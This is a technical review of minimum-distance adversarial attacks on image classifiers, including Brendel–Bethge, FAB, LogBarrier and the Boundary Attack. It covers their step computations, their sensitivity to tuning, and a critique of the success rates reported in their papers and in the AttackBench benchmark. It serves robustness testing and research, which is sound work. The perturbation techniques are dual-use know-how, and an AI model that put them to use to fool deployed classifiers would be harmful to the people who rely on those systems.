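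The dual helps because only two constraints tie the pixels together, the plane and the trust region. Give each of them a multiplier, λ for the plane and μ for the trust region. Once λ and μ are fixed, every pixel has its own best change, whatever the other pixels do. For ℓ2, with the squared distance as the objective, it is

δᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ + λgᵢ/2) / (1 + μ),

where gᵢ is the margin's gradient at pixel i. Any change that would take the pixel out of range stops at the limit. The solver therefore has to find two numbers instead of 3,072.

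On the two-pixel classifier, the unrestricted step has λ = 0.16 and μ = 0. With r = 0.1, the first step still has λ = 0.16, but μ rises to 4.33 and shortens the step. Carlini–Wagner must search for this weight of 0.16, while the Brendel–Bethge attack gets it by solving each small problem.

The posted code uses a different method for each norm:

| Norm to minimise | How the code finds the step |
|---|---|
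| ℓ2 | Combines a move to the plane with a move along it, fixes any pixels that reach the end of their range, and solves again for the rest |
| ℓ∞ | Bisects on the largest change allowed to any pixel |
| ℓ1, the sum of all changes | Searches over λ and μ with a quasi-Newton method |
| ℓ0, the number of changed values | Tries to solve without the trust region, then searches over λ and μ without derivatives if that step is too long |

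The ℓ2 method handles pixel limits better than clipping. Suppose the correct class on the two-pixel classifier had an output of 6.5 instead of 2. The nearest point on the plane would then be (0.78, 1.04), which is out of range. Clipping it to (0.78, 1) gives a margin of −0.16, so the classifier would still be correct. The ℓ2 method fixes the second pixel at 1 and solves again for the first, which gives (0.833, 1), a point on the boundary.

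Brendel and colleagues report that these solvers add little running time. Later timings support this for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues measured 26.6 milliseconds per forward pass for the ℓ2 attack, compared with 24.1 for DDN. The ℓ∞ attack took 61.3 milliseconds, compared with 24.8 for FMN.

### Curvature and slipped images

On a curved boundary, a step along the plane ends slightly off the boundary. If the boundary curves like a circle of radius R, a step of length s ends roughly s²/(2R) away from it. With R = 1, a step of 0.533 ends about 0.14 away, and a step of 0.1 ends only about 0.005 away. Shorter steps follow the boundary much more closely, which is why the attack uses a trust region.

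Which side of the boundary the image lands on depends on how the boundary curves. If the misclassified region bulges toward the original, the plane touches the bulge from outside, and the step ends in the correctly classified region. LogBarrier would backtrack here, but the Brendel–Bethge attack accepts the image and computes a new plane from it. The margin there is negative, so the plane constraint makes the next step raise it.

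The posted code targets a point slightly past the plane. From a current margin of m, each step targets a margin of |m|/10, whichever side the image is on. The code stops the bisection early, once the outputs of the right class and the leading wrong class are within 10% of each other, and keeps the last image it tried. For example, on the two-pixel classifier, starting from (1, 0), that image is (0.625, 0), which is correctly classified with a margin of −0.125. With a large trust region, the next step targets a margin of 0.0125 and ends at a distance of 0.4025, where the image is misclassified. The step after that reaches 0.40025.

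This correction may be too small when the boundary keeps curving the same way. On the circle with R = 1, a step of 0.1 leaves the image 0.005 inside the correctly classified region. The next step is meant to end 0.0005 beyond the boundary but misses by another 0.005, so the image is still correctly classified. The attack could take most of its steps this way without producing a closer adversarial example. According to a comment in the code, the best distance sometimes stops improving because the current image is on the wrong side of the boundary. When progress stalls, the code occasionally halves the trust region. A tester can also look for a misclassified image just beyond the final one, which takes only a few forward passes.

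The code also smooths the plane's direction from step to step by giving the new gradient a weight of 0.2 and the running average a weight of 0.8. This should dampen sudden changes, such as when the leading wrong class alternates, but the averaged plane lags behind a boundary that turns steadily.

### FAB projects from the other side

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also works with a flat estimate of the boundary, but it starts at the original image, or near it on restarts. Despite its name, it is therefore an outward search like PGD and DDN. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, developed it from DeepFool, which moves to the estimated boundary and stops at the first misclassified image. One round of FAB works like this:

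1. For each wrong class, estimate the boundary between it and the right class as a plane, and choose the plane closest to the current image.
2. Find the point p on that plane closest to the current image, and the point q on it closest to the original. Both must lie within the pixel range.
3. Move to (1 − α)p + αq. The weight α is the current image's distance from the plane divided by the sum of both images' distances from it, up to a maximum of 0.1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack goes 5% beyond each projection to make a label change more likely.
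4. If the new image is misclassified, save it if it is the closest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back toward the original and begin the next round from there.

Step 2 accounts for the pixel range when it finds the points, while DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. The computation takes about as long as sorting the pixel values. If the plane doesn't pass through the pixel range, FAB moves every relevant pixel to the end of its range that brings the image closest to the plane.

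With the same plane and no trust region, the Brendel–Bethge attack would step to q. Both attacks therefore use the same information about the original image but limit its influence differently. Brendel–Bethge moves toward q but limits the step's length. FAB moves mostly toward p and gives q a weight of at most 0.1, because the plane is accurate near the current image but may be wrong near q.

When FAB starts from the two-pixel classifier's original image, p and q are the same point, so it goes straight toward the nearest boundary point. A restart at (0.2, 0) shows the effect of the bias toward q. Ignoring the extra 5%, p is (0.368, 0.224), which is 0.431 from the original image, and q is (0.24, 0.32). The bias moves the new image to (0.355, 0.234), reducing the distance to 0.425. In each later round, the backward step and the bias together remove about 18% of the remaining sideways error.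 After ten more rounds, the distance is 0.4005.

After its last round, FAB searches along the line between the closest misclassified image and the original. It uses the margins at both ends to estimate where the line crosses the boundary, checks that point and repeats, using three forward passes in total. When FAB restarts, it begins at a random image half as far from the original as the best adversarial example so far.

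Croce and Hein tested these additions on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, and each one improved on DeepFool. With the same number of restarts, FAB did better with the bias than without it. Like LogBarrier's push, the planes used by FAB and Brendel–Bethge don't depend on the scale of the classifier's outputs.

Searching over wrong classes is slow because it needs the gradient of every output, which means 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Pintor and colleagues timed FAB at about 84 milliseconds per forward pass on the CIFAR-10 network, more than three times as long as FMN. Croce and Hein therefore also offer a targeted version that works with one wrong class per run and counts any misclassification as a success. When they ran it on the most likely wrong classes in turn, it almost always beat the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always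 did worse on MNIST.

Recent evaluations don't always include these attacks. The seven minimum-distance attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026 include neither FAB nor Brendel–Bethge.

### How much the trust region matters

The trust region is the main setting of the Brendel–Bethge attack. Brendel and colleagues tested how much it matters by running their attack, Carlini–Wagner and PGD for 1,000 steps with eight settings and five repetitions each. They kept the best result for each image as a baseline, then measured how much performance fell with fewer or worse settings.

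Making the trust region 100 times larger or smaller than its best value reduced the Brendel–Bethge attack's performance by less than 15%. Changing Carlini–Wagner's learning rate by a factor of only 10 reduced its performance by almost 50%, and larger changes made it useless. PGD was less sensitive than Carlini–Wagner but still performed much worse when its steps were too small. Using one trust region for all classifiers did not reduce the Brendel–Bethge attack's performance further, while a shared setting reduced Carlini–Wagner's by another 16%.

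Repeating the attacks mattered more than tuning them. With five repetitions, using one setting instead of eight made all three attacks about 4% worse. With one setting and one repetition, Brendel–Bethge was between 15% and 19% worse, and the other two attacks worsened by similar amounts.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Brendel and colleagues to analyse why the trust region had so little effect, but the paper doesn't do so. The reason is probably partly that r only sets an upper limit on the step size, so raising it changes nothing once it is larger than the best step. In the 2019 code, wielandbrendel multiplies the setting by the number of pixel values, so the default of 1 gives a radius of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. No two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, so this trust region has no effect. Foolbox now uses a default of 0.001, which would give a radius of about 3.1 with the same scaling.

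A small radius mainly makes the attack slower. On the two-pixel classifier, covering the distance of 0.533 takes six steps with r = 0.1 and 534 with r = 0.001. Both fit within the study's 1,000 steps, but an attack limited to 100 steps with the smaller radius would cover less than a fifth of the distance, so the result applies to long runs.

Later tests by Pintor and colleagues were less favourable. They gave each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run and compared the best settings for each image with one setting for all images. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

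| Attack | Best settings for each image | Same settings for all images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 28% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 17% |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 10% |

Brendel–Bethge also lost clearly more than Carlini–Wagner on three of the other five classifiers for which both had a median distance. The two were about equal on a fourth, and Carlini–Wagner lost more on the fifth. The ℓ0 attack lost the most. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, its median rose from 8 changed pixels to 152, while FMN's rose from 9 to 33.

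These figures don't isolate the effect of the trust region. Pintor and colleagues started Brendel–Bethge from random images of other classes, and the best result for each image was also the best of three starts. Some of the increase may therefore come from bad starting points, which would fit the losses Brendel and colleagues saw with a single repetition. A tester with a limited budget would probably gain more from trying extra starting images than from tuning r more finely.

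## Success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks

The papers that introduced the Boundary Attack, LogBarrier and the Brendel–Bethge attack came out between 2017 and 2019. Each compares its attack with gradient-based rivals, but they use different measures. The Boundary Attack paper (2017) reports median distances, the LogBarrier paper mostly reports success rates at fixed thresholds, and the Brendel–Bethge paper reports the classifier's accuracy after an attack. The first two papers left most rival attacks at their default settings, while the third tuned every attack it tested, so a win in that paper is stronger evidence.

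### The Boundary Attack in 2017

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on five undefended networks. Two were small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Carlini and Wagner had also used, and the other three were standard pretrained ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. They compared the attack with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner at its default settings, and FGSM with a search for the smallest step that changes the label. No attack had to meet a threshold, so they compared the attacks only by distance.

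The table gives ordinary median ℓ2 distances, converted from the published scores, which are squared. For example, the Boundary Attack's MNIST score of 0.0036 becomes √(784 × 0.0036), or 1.68. The ImageNet conversions assume the usual input sizes for these networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
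| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack beat Carlini–Wagner on every network except the MNIST one, even though it uses only labels. The scores are squared distances, so they exaggerate the gaps. On ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner's score was 2.2 times the Boundary Attack's (2.2 × 10⁻⁷ against 1.0 × 10⁻⁷), but its distance was only about 1.5 times as large. DeepFool beat both on all three ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack came first only on CIFAR-10, where it beat DeepFool by about 2%.

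Default settings probably made Carlini–Wagner's results somewhat worse. When Brendel and colleagues tuned the attack for their 2019 paper, its median distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.14 instead of 0.18. The two tests used different images and perhaps different weights, but much of the Boundary Attack's lead on that network may have come from running Carlini–Wagner with default settings.

The costs were very far apart. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, the three attacks needed roughly this many passes per image:

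| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 | 0.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0.12 |

If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, the Boundary Attack used nearly 40 times as much computation as Carlini–Wagner and about 27,000 times as much as DeepFool, which found smaller perturbations. A tester with access to gradients would have had little reason to choose the Boundary Attack for an undefended network like this one.

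The Boundary Attack did worse when it had to reach a chosen class. In the targeted tests, Brendel and colleagues compared it only with Carlini–Wagner, and its median distance was larger on all three networks, by about 5% on CIFAR-10, 16% on MNIST and 32% on VGG-19. The only defended networks they tested used defensive distillation, which masks gradients, so the paper has no results for adversarially trained networks.

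### LogBarrier on undefended networks

Finlay and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. They used one network for MNIST, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and two networks for CIFAR-10, the shallow AllCNN and the much deeper ResNeXt34. They took all the comparison attacks from the Foolbox library and used the default settings, except that they limited the Boundary Attack to 5,000 iterations.

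The table gives ℓ2 success rates at a fixed threshold, with the mean distance in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 2.3 | AllCNN, ε = 0.47 | ResNeXt34, ε = 0.47 | ImageNet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogBarrier | 99.1% (1.29) | 98.7% (0.163) | 99.9% (0.121) | 98.4% (0.38) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% (1.27) | 97.3% (0.172) | 90.4% (0.239) | 74.9% (0.89) |
| PGD | 52.6% (2.54) | 86.6% (0.318) | 59.8% (0.688) | 90.0% (0.42) |
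| Boundary Attack | 97.2% (1.41) | 98.7% (0.163) | 99.6% (0.111) | 48.8% (1.55) |

LogBarrier had the highest success rate on every network, though it tied for first on AllCNN. Some of its leads were very small. On MNIST, it fooled the network on six more images than Carlini–Wagner did, but Carlini–Wagner had a slightly smaller mean distance. On ResNeXt34, the Boundary Attack had the smallest mean distance despite the cap on its iterations. LogBarrier's main advantage in this table is its consistency, since each rival did badly on at least one network.

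In ℓ∞ the only rival was iterated FGSM:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | AllCNN, ε = 8/255 | ResNeXt34, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogBarrier | 94.8% (0.157) | 100% (0.0062) | 98.7% (0.0051) | 95.2% (0.0127) |
| Iterated FGSM | 73.4% (0.249) | 93.1% (0.0114) | 75.8% (0.0270) | 99.6% (0.0024) |

LogBarrier did clearly better on the first three networks and worse on ImageNet. Finlay and colleagues call the ImageNet difference slight, which fits the success rates better than the distances. LogBarrier failed on 24 of the 500 images and iterated FGSM failed on 2, but LogBarrier's mean distance was about five times as large as iterated FGSM's.

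A few hard images can explain at most part of that gap, because LogBarrier also did worse on ordinary ImageNet images. The paper also reports the variance of the distances, which limits how much the 4.8% of images beyond the threshold can have added to LogBarrier's mean. Given that limit, the other 95.2% must have averaged at least 0.004, well above iterated FGSM's average of 0.0024 for all images.

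On ImageNet, LogBarrier succeeded only if it pushed the correct class out of the network's top five, but it is unclear from the paper whether the other attacks had to meet the same standard. If they only had to change the top label, their task was easier. That would make LogBarrier's ℓ2 lead more impressive and could partly explain why it did worse in ℓ∞.

### Why the CIFAR-10 results point both ways

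Finlay and colleagues also trained the ResNeXt34 network on adversarial examples and attacked it in ℓ∞:

| Attack | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Distance needed to fool 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogBarrier | 23.4% | 48.1% | 0.096 |
| Iterated FGSM | 31.6% | 54.9% | 0.138 |

Iterated FGSM had a higher success rate at both thresholds, but LogBarrier needed a smaller distance to fool 90% of images. These results are consistent because each row gives three points on one curve of success rate against threshold. Iterated FGSM's curve is higher at 8/255 (0.031), but LogBarrier's reaches 90% at 0.096 and iterated FGSM's only at 0.138, so the curves must cross somewhere between 0.031 and 0.096.

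A plausible reason is that the attacks fail on different images. When the boundary is close, gradients at the original image often lead directly to it, while LogBarrier starts from a noisy image and may end at a more distant part of the boundary. When the boundary is far away, a search that starts at the original image can stall before reaching it, whereas LogBarrier starts with a misclassified image and only has to move it closer to the original. This explanation fits the numbers, but the paper has no experiment that would confirm it.

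At the customary threshold of 8/255, iterated FGSM succeeded on 68 more images in 1,000 than LogBarrier. LogBarrier began to do better at about 24/255, three times that threshold.

Finlay and colleagues also make the stronger claim that LogBarrier fooled the defended network on all images at a smaller distance than iterated FGSM needed on the undefended one. That may be true of the last few images, where the two curves approach 100%. But to fool 90% of the images, LogBarrier needed a larger distance on the defended network (0.096) than iterated FGSM did on the undefended one (0.066).

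### Default settings and a second set of results

The attacks compared with LogBarrier could probably have achieved higher success rates. PGD's ℓ2 success rate of 52.6% on an undefended MNIST network is suspiciously low. Croce and Hein chose PGD's step size by trying six values on several networks, then ran it on a different undefended MNIST network that was somewhat easier to fool. From a single start, PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 1.2% at a threshold of 2.0. Finlay and colleagues mention that tuning LogBarrier was relatively quick, so it had at least some tuning that the other attacks lacked.

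The 5,000-iteration cap on the Boundary Attack mattered most on ImageNet. In its basic form the attack makes one or two predictions per iteration, so the cap would allow less than 1% of the 1.2 million forward passes it needed to converge on a ResNet-50 in 2017. Its 48.8% success rate on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how well it works when it can run to convergence. On CIFAR-10 it matched or beat LogBarrier's mean distance even with the cap.

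The paper's figures for iterated FGSM are also inconsistent. On the undefended MNIST network at a threshold of 0.3, the attack's success rate is 73.4% in one table and 62.5% in another. Both tables cover the same 1,000 images and give 94.8% for LogBarrier. The conference poster by Finlay and colleagues also gives 73.4% for iterated FGSM. The paper does not explain the difference of 109 images, which is larger than the gap between the two attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

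On the adversarially trained MNIST network, iterated FGSM needed to change pixels by up to 0.651, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fool 90% of the images. This is worse than replacing every image with uniform mid-grey, which changes no pixel by more than 0.5. The network gives that grey image a single label, which is wrong for about 90% of MNIST digits.

The next year's results raise similar doubts about LogBarrier itself. Pooladian and colleagues, who include all three LogBarrier authors, reran the attack at its default settings for the ProxLogBarrier paper. They used similar networks and the same numbers of images, but the images and the trained weights may have differed. The table shows success rates in ℓ∞:

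| Network and threshold | LogBarrier, first paper | LogBarrier, rerun | PGD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended, 0.3 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.3 | 95.4% | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended, 8/255 | 98.7% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 48.1% | 28.3% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended, 8/255 | 95.2% | 7.7% | 98.6% |

LogBarrier did worse on all five networks in the rerun, and PGD now beat it on four. The paper doesn't explain the change. The rerun clearly went wrong on ImageNet, where LogBarrier's median distance was 0.616. Its median on the adversarially trained MNIST network was 0.548. In both cases, a uniform grey image would have been closer to the original. The attack may have stopped far from the boundary, so the rerun doesn't prove that the original success rates were too high. It does show that LogBarrier's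 ℓ∞ version can fail badly at default settings, even when its own authors run it.

The ℓ2 results held up better. At the thresholds in the earlier table, LogBarrier's success rate was 98.9% on MNIST, 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and 88.3% on ImageNet. But Carlini–Wagner did better on CIFAR-10, at 96.0%, which reverses the order from the first paper.

ProxLogBarrier did much better than LogBarrier on the smaller images, fooling the undefended networks on 100% of MNIST images and 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images within the same ℓ∞ thresholds. On ImageNet it fooled the network on only 33.8% of images. Pooladian and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks have poor decision boundaries in ℓ∞, which would hurt an attack that depends on them. DeepFool's result casts doubt on this explanation, because DeepFool also steps toward an estimate of the boundary, yet it succeeded on every image in the same test, with a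 median distance of 0.0028.

### The claim about adversarial training on MNIST

Finlay and colleagues drew a striking conclusion from their MNIST results. They wrote that adversarial training had not significantly increased the distance needed to fool the network on all images. These are their ℓ∞ results:

| Attack and network | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.3 | Distance needed to fool 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
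| LogBarrier, undefended | 15.7% | 94.8% | 0.227 |
| LogBarrier, adversarially trained | 2.9% | 95.4% | 0.285 |
| Iterated FGSM, undefended | 12.4% | 62.5% | 0.460 |
| Iterated FGSM, adversarially trained | 3.0% | 53.8% | 0.651 |

The training helped at a threshold of 0.1, where LogBarrier's success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. At 0.3 it did not change LogBarrier's success rate, and the distance needed to fool the classifier on 90% of images rose by only about a quarter.

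These results are for a network that Finlay and colleagues trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The network that Mądry's group released is much harder to fool. In the group's own tests at a threshold of 0.3, the strongest PGD attack left it 89.3% accurate. Croce and Hein later attacked it with several methods, using up to 100 restarts, and the best result at that threshold left it 87.2% accurate. An attack with a 95.4% success rate would have left it less than 5% accurate.

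Finlay and colleagues' network was much less robust than the public one. Iterated FGSM, a fairly weak attack, fooled it on 53.8% of images at default settings, a far higher rate than the strongest attacks achieved on the public network. LogBarrier could in principle have found adversarial examples that all those attacks missed, but the iterated FGSM result makes this unlikely.

Other measurements also contradict the claim that adversarial training barely works on MNIST. Using FAB, Croce and Hein measured a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.066 for an undefended network and 0.326, almost five times as large, for the public adversarially trained network from the same group. Pooladian and colleagues found a smaller effect on their networks, where adversarial training raised ProxLogBarrier's median distance from 0.167 to 0.324. Even their best attack succeeded on only 32.9% of images within 0.3. The 95.4%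 is evidence only that adversarial training can produce a weak network.

### A network with a proven limit

Finlay and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with a provable defence, Wong and Kolter's convex adversarial polytope. This method trains a network and proves an upper limit on the share of images that any attack can succeed on. The limit for this network was 5.82% at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1. LogBarrier and iterated FGSM each succeeded on at most 3% of images.

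Such a network is useful for checking an attack's code, because a success rate clearly above the limit would reveal a mistake. It is less useful for comparing attacks, because a perfect attack would have succeeded on between about 3% and 5.82% of images, which leaves little room for one attack to beat another. The gap between those two figures may come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed or from a proven limit that is higher than the true maximum, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

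### The Brendel–Bethge attack against tuned rivals

In their 2019 paper, Brendel and colleagues gave competing attacks a much better chance of succeeding. They tested six networks, five of them defended, using the developers' released versions so that badly trained copies could not distort the results. They ran each attack on 1,000 images with a range of settings, up to 96 for Carlini–Wagner, and five repetitions of each.

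The ℓ∞ thresholds differed by network. The target was about 50% accuracy under the best attack, but the actual figures ranged from 31% to 70%. Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and with a version of PGD that uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. The table shows the accuracy left after untargeted attacks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Network | Threshold | PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge |
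|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained (Mądry) | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence (Wong and Kolter) | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Mądry) | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that other researchers had already broken. The sixth network, which used defensive distillation, is not in the table. The new attack beat PGD on that network by less than one point.

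On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the advantage over PGD was one image in 1,000. Three different attacks left the network with almost the same accuracy, so they may all be close to the true limit, but they could also all miss the same adversarial examples. The three accuracies look high compared with an outside evaluation that Brendel and colleagues cite, which left the network 44.7% accurate at a threshold of 8/255, only slightly above 0.03. For their own figures, they may have counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which would raise all three accuracies.

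The gain of 11 points on Mądry's MNIST network is harder to interpret because the test used perturbations of 0.33, and Mądry's group trained the network only for perturbations of up to 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already stated that the network should be expected to do poorly against PGD above 0.3, and that retraining at larger thresholds did not work.

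Just above 0.3, the network's accuracy falls off a cliff. Croce and Hein measured the following accuracies with PGD and 100 restarts:

| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 91.4% | 87.6% | 64.7% | 13.8% |

Between 0.325 and 0.35, accuracy drops by about two points for every 0.001 added to the threshold. At that rate, a lead of 11 points corresponds to perturbations only about 0.005 smaller, or less than 2%. The attack was better than PGD, but at this threshold a small reduction in perturbation size makes a large difference in accuracy. Giving PGD the Adam optimiser closed more than half of the gap.

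The largest gains, on ResNet-50 and the logit-pairing network, came at tiny thresholds. The ResNet-50 threshold of 0.0006 is less than a sixth of the gap between neighbouring levels in a 256-level image file, so saving the image would erase the perturbation. Finding very small perturbations is a fair test of an attack's precision, but it provides little evidence about performance at ordinary thresholds. Brendel and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation had already reduced the logit-pairing network's accuracy to 0.6% at 16/255, so a better attack could gain almost nothing there.

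The Brendel–Bethge attack differed from PGD both in following the boundary and in using the gradient of the margin, where PGD maximised cross-entropy. The 2019 results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from following the boundary. PGD with a margin loss, which did better in Croce and Hein's tests, would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed part of the gap on some networks.

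The ℓ2 comparison avoids that problem to some extent, because Carlini–Wagner uses a margin-based penalty. These are the median distances for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained (Mądry) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence (Wong and Kolter) | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Mądry) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
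| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The new attack was best on every network, by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 and a large one on both defended MNIST networks. On Mądry's MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner's median distance was almost three times as large as the new attack's, even after tuning. A tester who relied on Carlini–Wagner would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness in ℓ2.

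Croce and Hein's later results support the low figure. FAB's mean distance was 1.12 on the same MNIST network and 1.00 on the undefended network from the same group. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations had therefore added very little ℓ2 robustness, though weaker attacks had made the gain look larger.

When Brendel and colleagues required attacks to produce a particular wrong class, their own attack still did best in all but one comparison. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, at a threshold of 0.06, its lead over PGD grew from 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The exception was the logit-pairing network in ℓ∞, where PGD with Adam reduced accuracy to 0.6% and the new attack reduced it to 0.9%, a difference of three images.

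The paper reports its largest gains in the ℓ1 norm and in the number of changed pixels, but the attacks it used for comparison in these categories were often weak. SparseFool is designed to change as few pixels as possible, yet its median score on all five networks tested corresponds to changing every pixel. The ℓ1 results include a stronger attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner called EAD, but its median distance on Mądry's MNIST network was still about five times that of the new attack.

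All these figures are based on the best of many runs on each image, up to 480 for Carlini–Wagner, so a single run is likely to give weaker results.

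## Success rates under equal computing budgets

The papers that introduced the Boundary Attack, LogBarrier and the Brendel–Bethge attack reported ℓ2 distances of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.13, respectively, on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because one is a mean and the others are medians, LogBarrier was tested on a harder task, and the attacks used very different amounts of computation.

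Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench (AAAI 2025) to remove these differences. It runs every attack on the same networks and images with the same computing budget.

### How AttackBench runs and scores an attack

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. Each attack may use a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. Restarts and internal searches count toward the same limit. Cinà and colleagues attacked one undefended and four defended CIFAR-10 networks on the whole test set of 10,000 images, and one undefended and three defended ImageNet networks on 5,000 images.

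To enforce the limit, AttackBench wraps each network in code that counts the passes. Once an image has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the misclassified image closest to the original found during the attack.

Almost every implementation kept its default settings. The main exception was Carlini–Wagner, whose usual 10,000 steps for each penalty weight would have exceeded the budget. The results therefore show how the attacks perform without tuning, and tuned attacks may do much better.

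The ranking uses a score that Cinà and colleagues call optimality. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances give a curve of accuracy against threshold for an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the threshold at which that curve reaches zero, and a the network's accuracy before any attack. If S is the area under an attack's own curve between 0 and ε₀, and S* is the area under the best curve, then

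score = (aε₀ − S) / (aε₀ − S*).

An attack that always matches the best distance scores 1, or 100%. One that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose the best distances for four images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Here ε₀ is 0.4 and a is 1. The area under the best curve is 0.25. The area under the attack's curve is 0.275, because the 0.8 lies beyond ε₀ and counts as 0.4. The score is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 83%.

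Missing the fourth image by a factor of two did not lower the attack's score, because the hardest image determines ε₀. In the extreme case of the hypothetical attacks A and B from the first section, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, even though only B fools the classifier on every image within 0.4.

A few images that need unusually large perturbations can also make attacks' scores more similar. If the best distances average 1 and the hardest image needs a distance of 5, an attack whose perturbations are all 10% too large still scores about 97.5%. Small differences in score near the top of the ranking can therefore correspond to noticeable differences in distance.

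### The leading attacks

These were the five best attacks on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over the five networks:

| Rank | ℓ2 | Score | ℓ∞ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN | 92.9% | Targeted APGD | 97.6% |
| 2 | APGD | 92.9% | APGD | 97.5% |
| 3 | Targeted APGD | 92.2% | Iterated FGSM | 94.6% |
| 4 | PDGD | 91.7% | PGD | 93.2% |
| 5 | FMN | 90.8% | PDPGD | 90.8% |

Targeted APGD targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the closest misclassified image. PDGD and PDPGD are primal-dual attacks, which adjust the weight on misclassification during the search, much as ALMA does. PDPGD also reduces the distance in a separate proximal step, as ProxLogBarrier does.

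The ImageNet results were similar. DDN came first in ℓ2, followed by targeted APGD, iterated FGSM, FMN and APGD. In ℓ∞ the order was targeted APGD, PDPGD, FMN, iterated FGSM and APGD, with scores between 97.0% and 99.2%. None of these attacks has to start from a misclassified image, although FMN can.

APGD is a fixed-threshold attack, so it had to divide its 2,000 passes among ten thresholds. It still ranked high, matching attacks designed to find the minimum distance.

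The averages hide large differences between networks. The table shows ℓ2 scores on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarially trained (Stutz) | Adversarially trained (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 98.4% |

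ALMA tied for first on the undefended network and came first on Wang's, but it missed the overall top five because it did badly on Stutz's network and on the fifth network, which masks its gradients. FAB also failed on the network with masked gradients, but its success rate averaged 94.0% on the other four, ahead of APGD's 92.9%. For a tester whose network resembles Wang's, the overall ranking is a misleading guide to ALMA and FAB.

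### What the leaders have in common

Cinà and colleagues credit two features for the best results. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its length doesn't determine how far the image moves. Many also reduce their step size during the run, and no attack that ranked first uses a fixed step. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common among the leading attacks.

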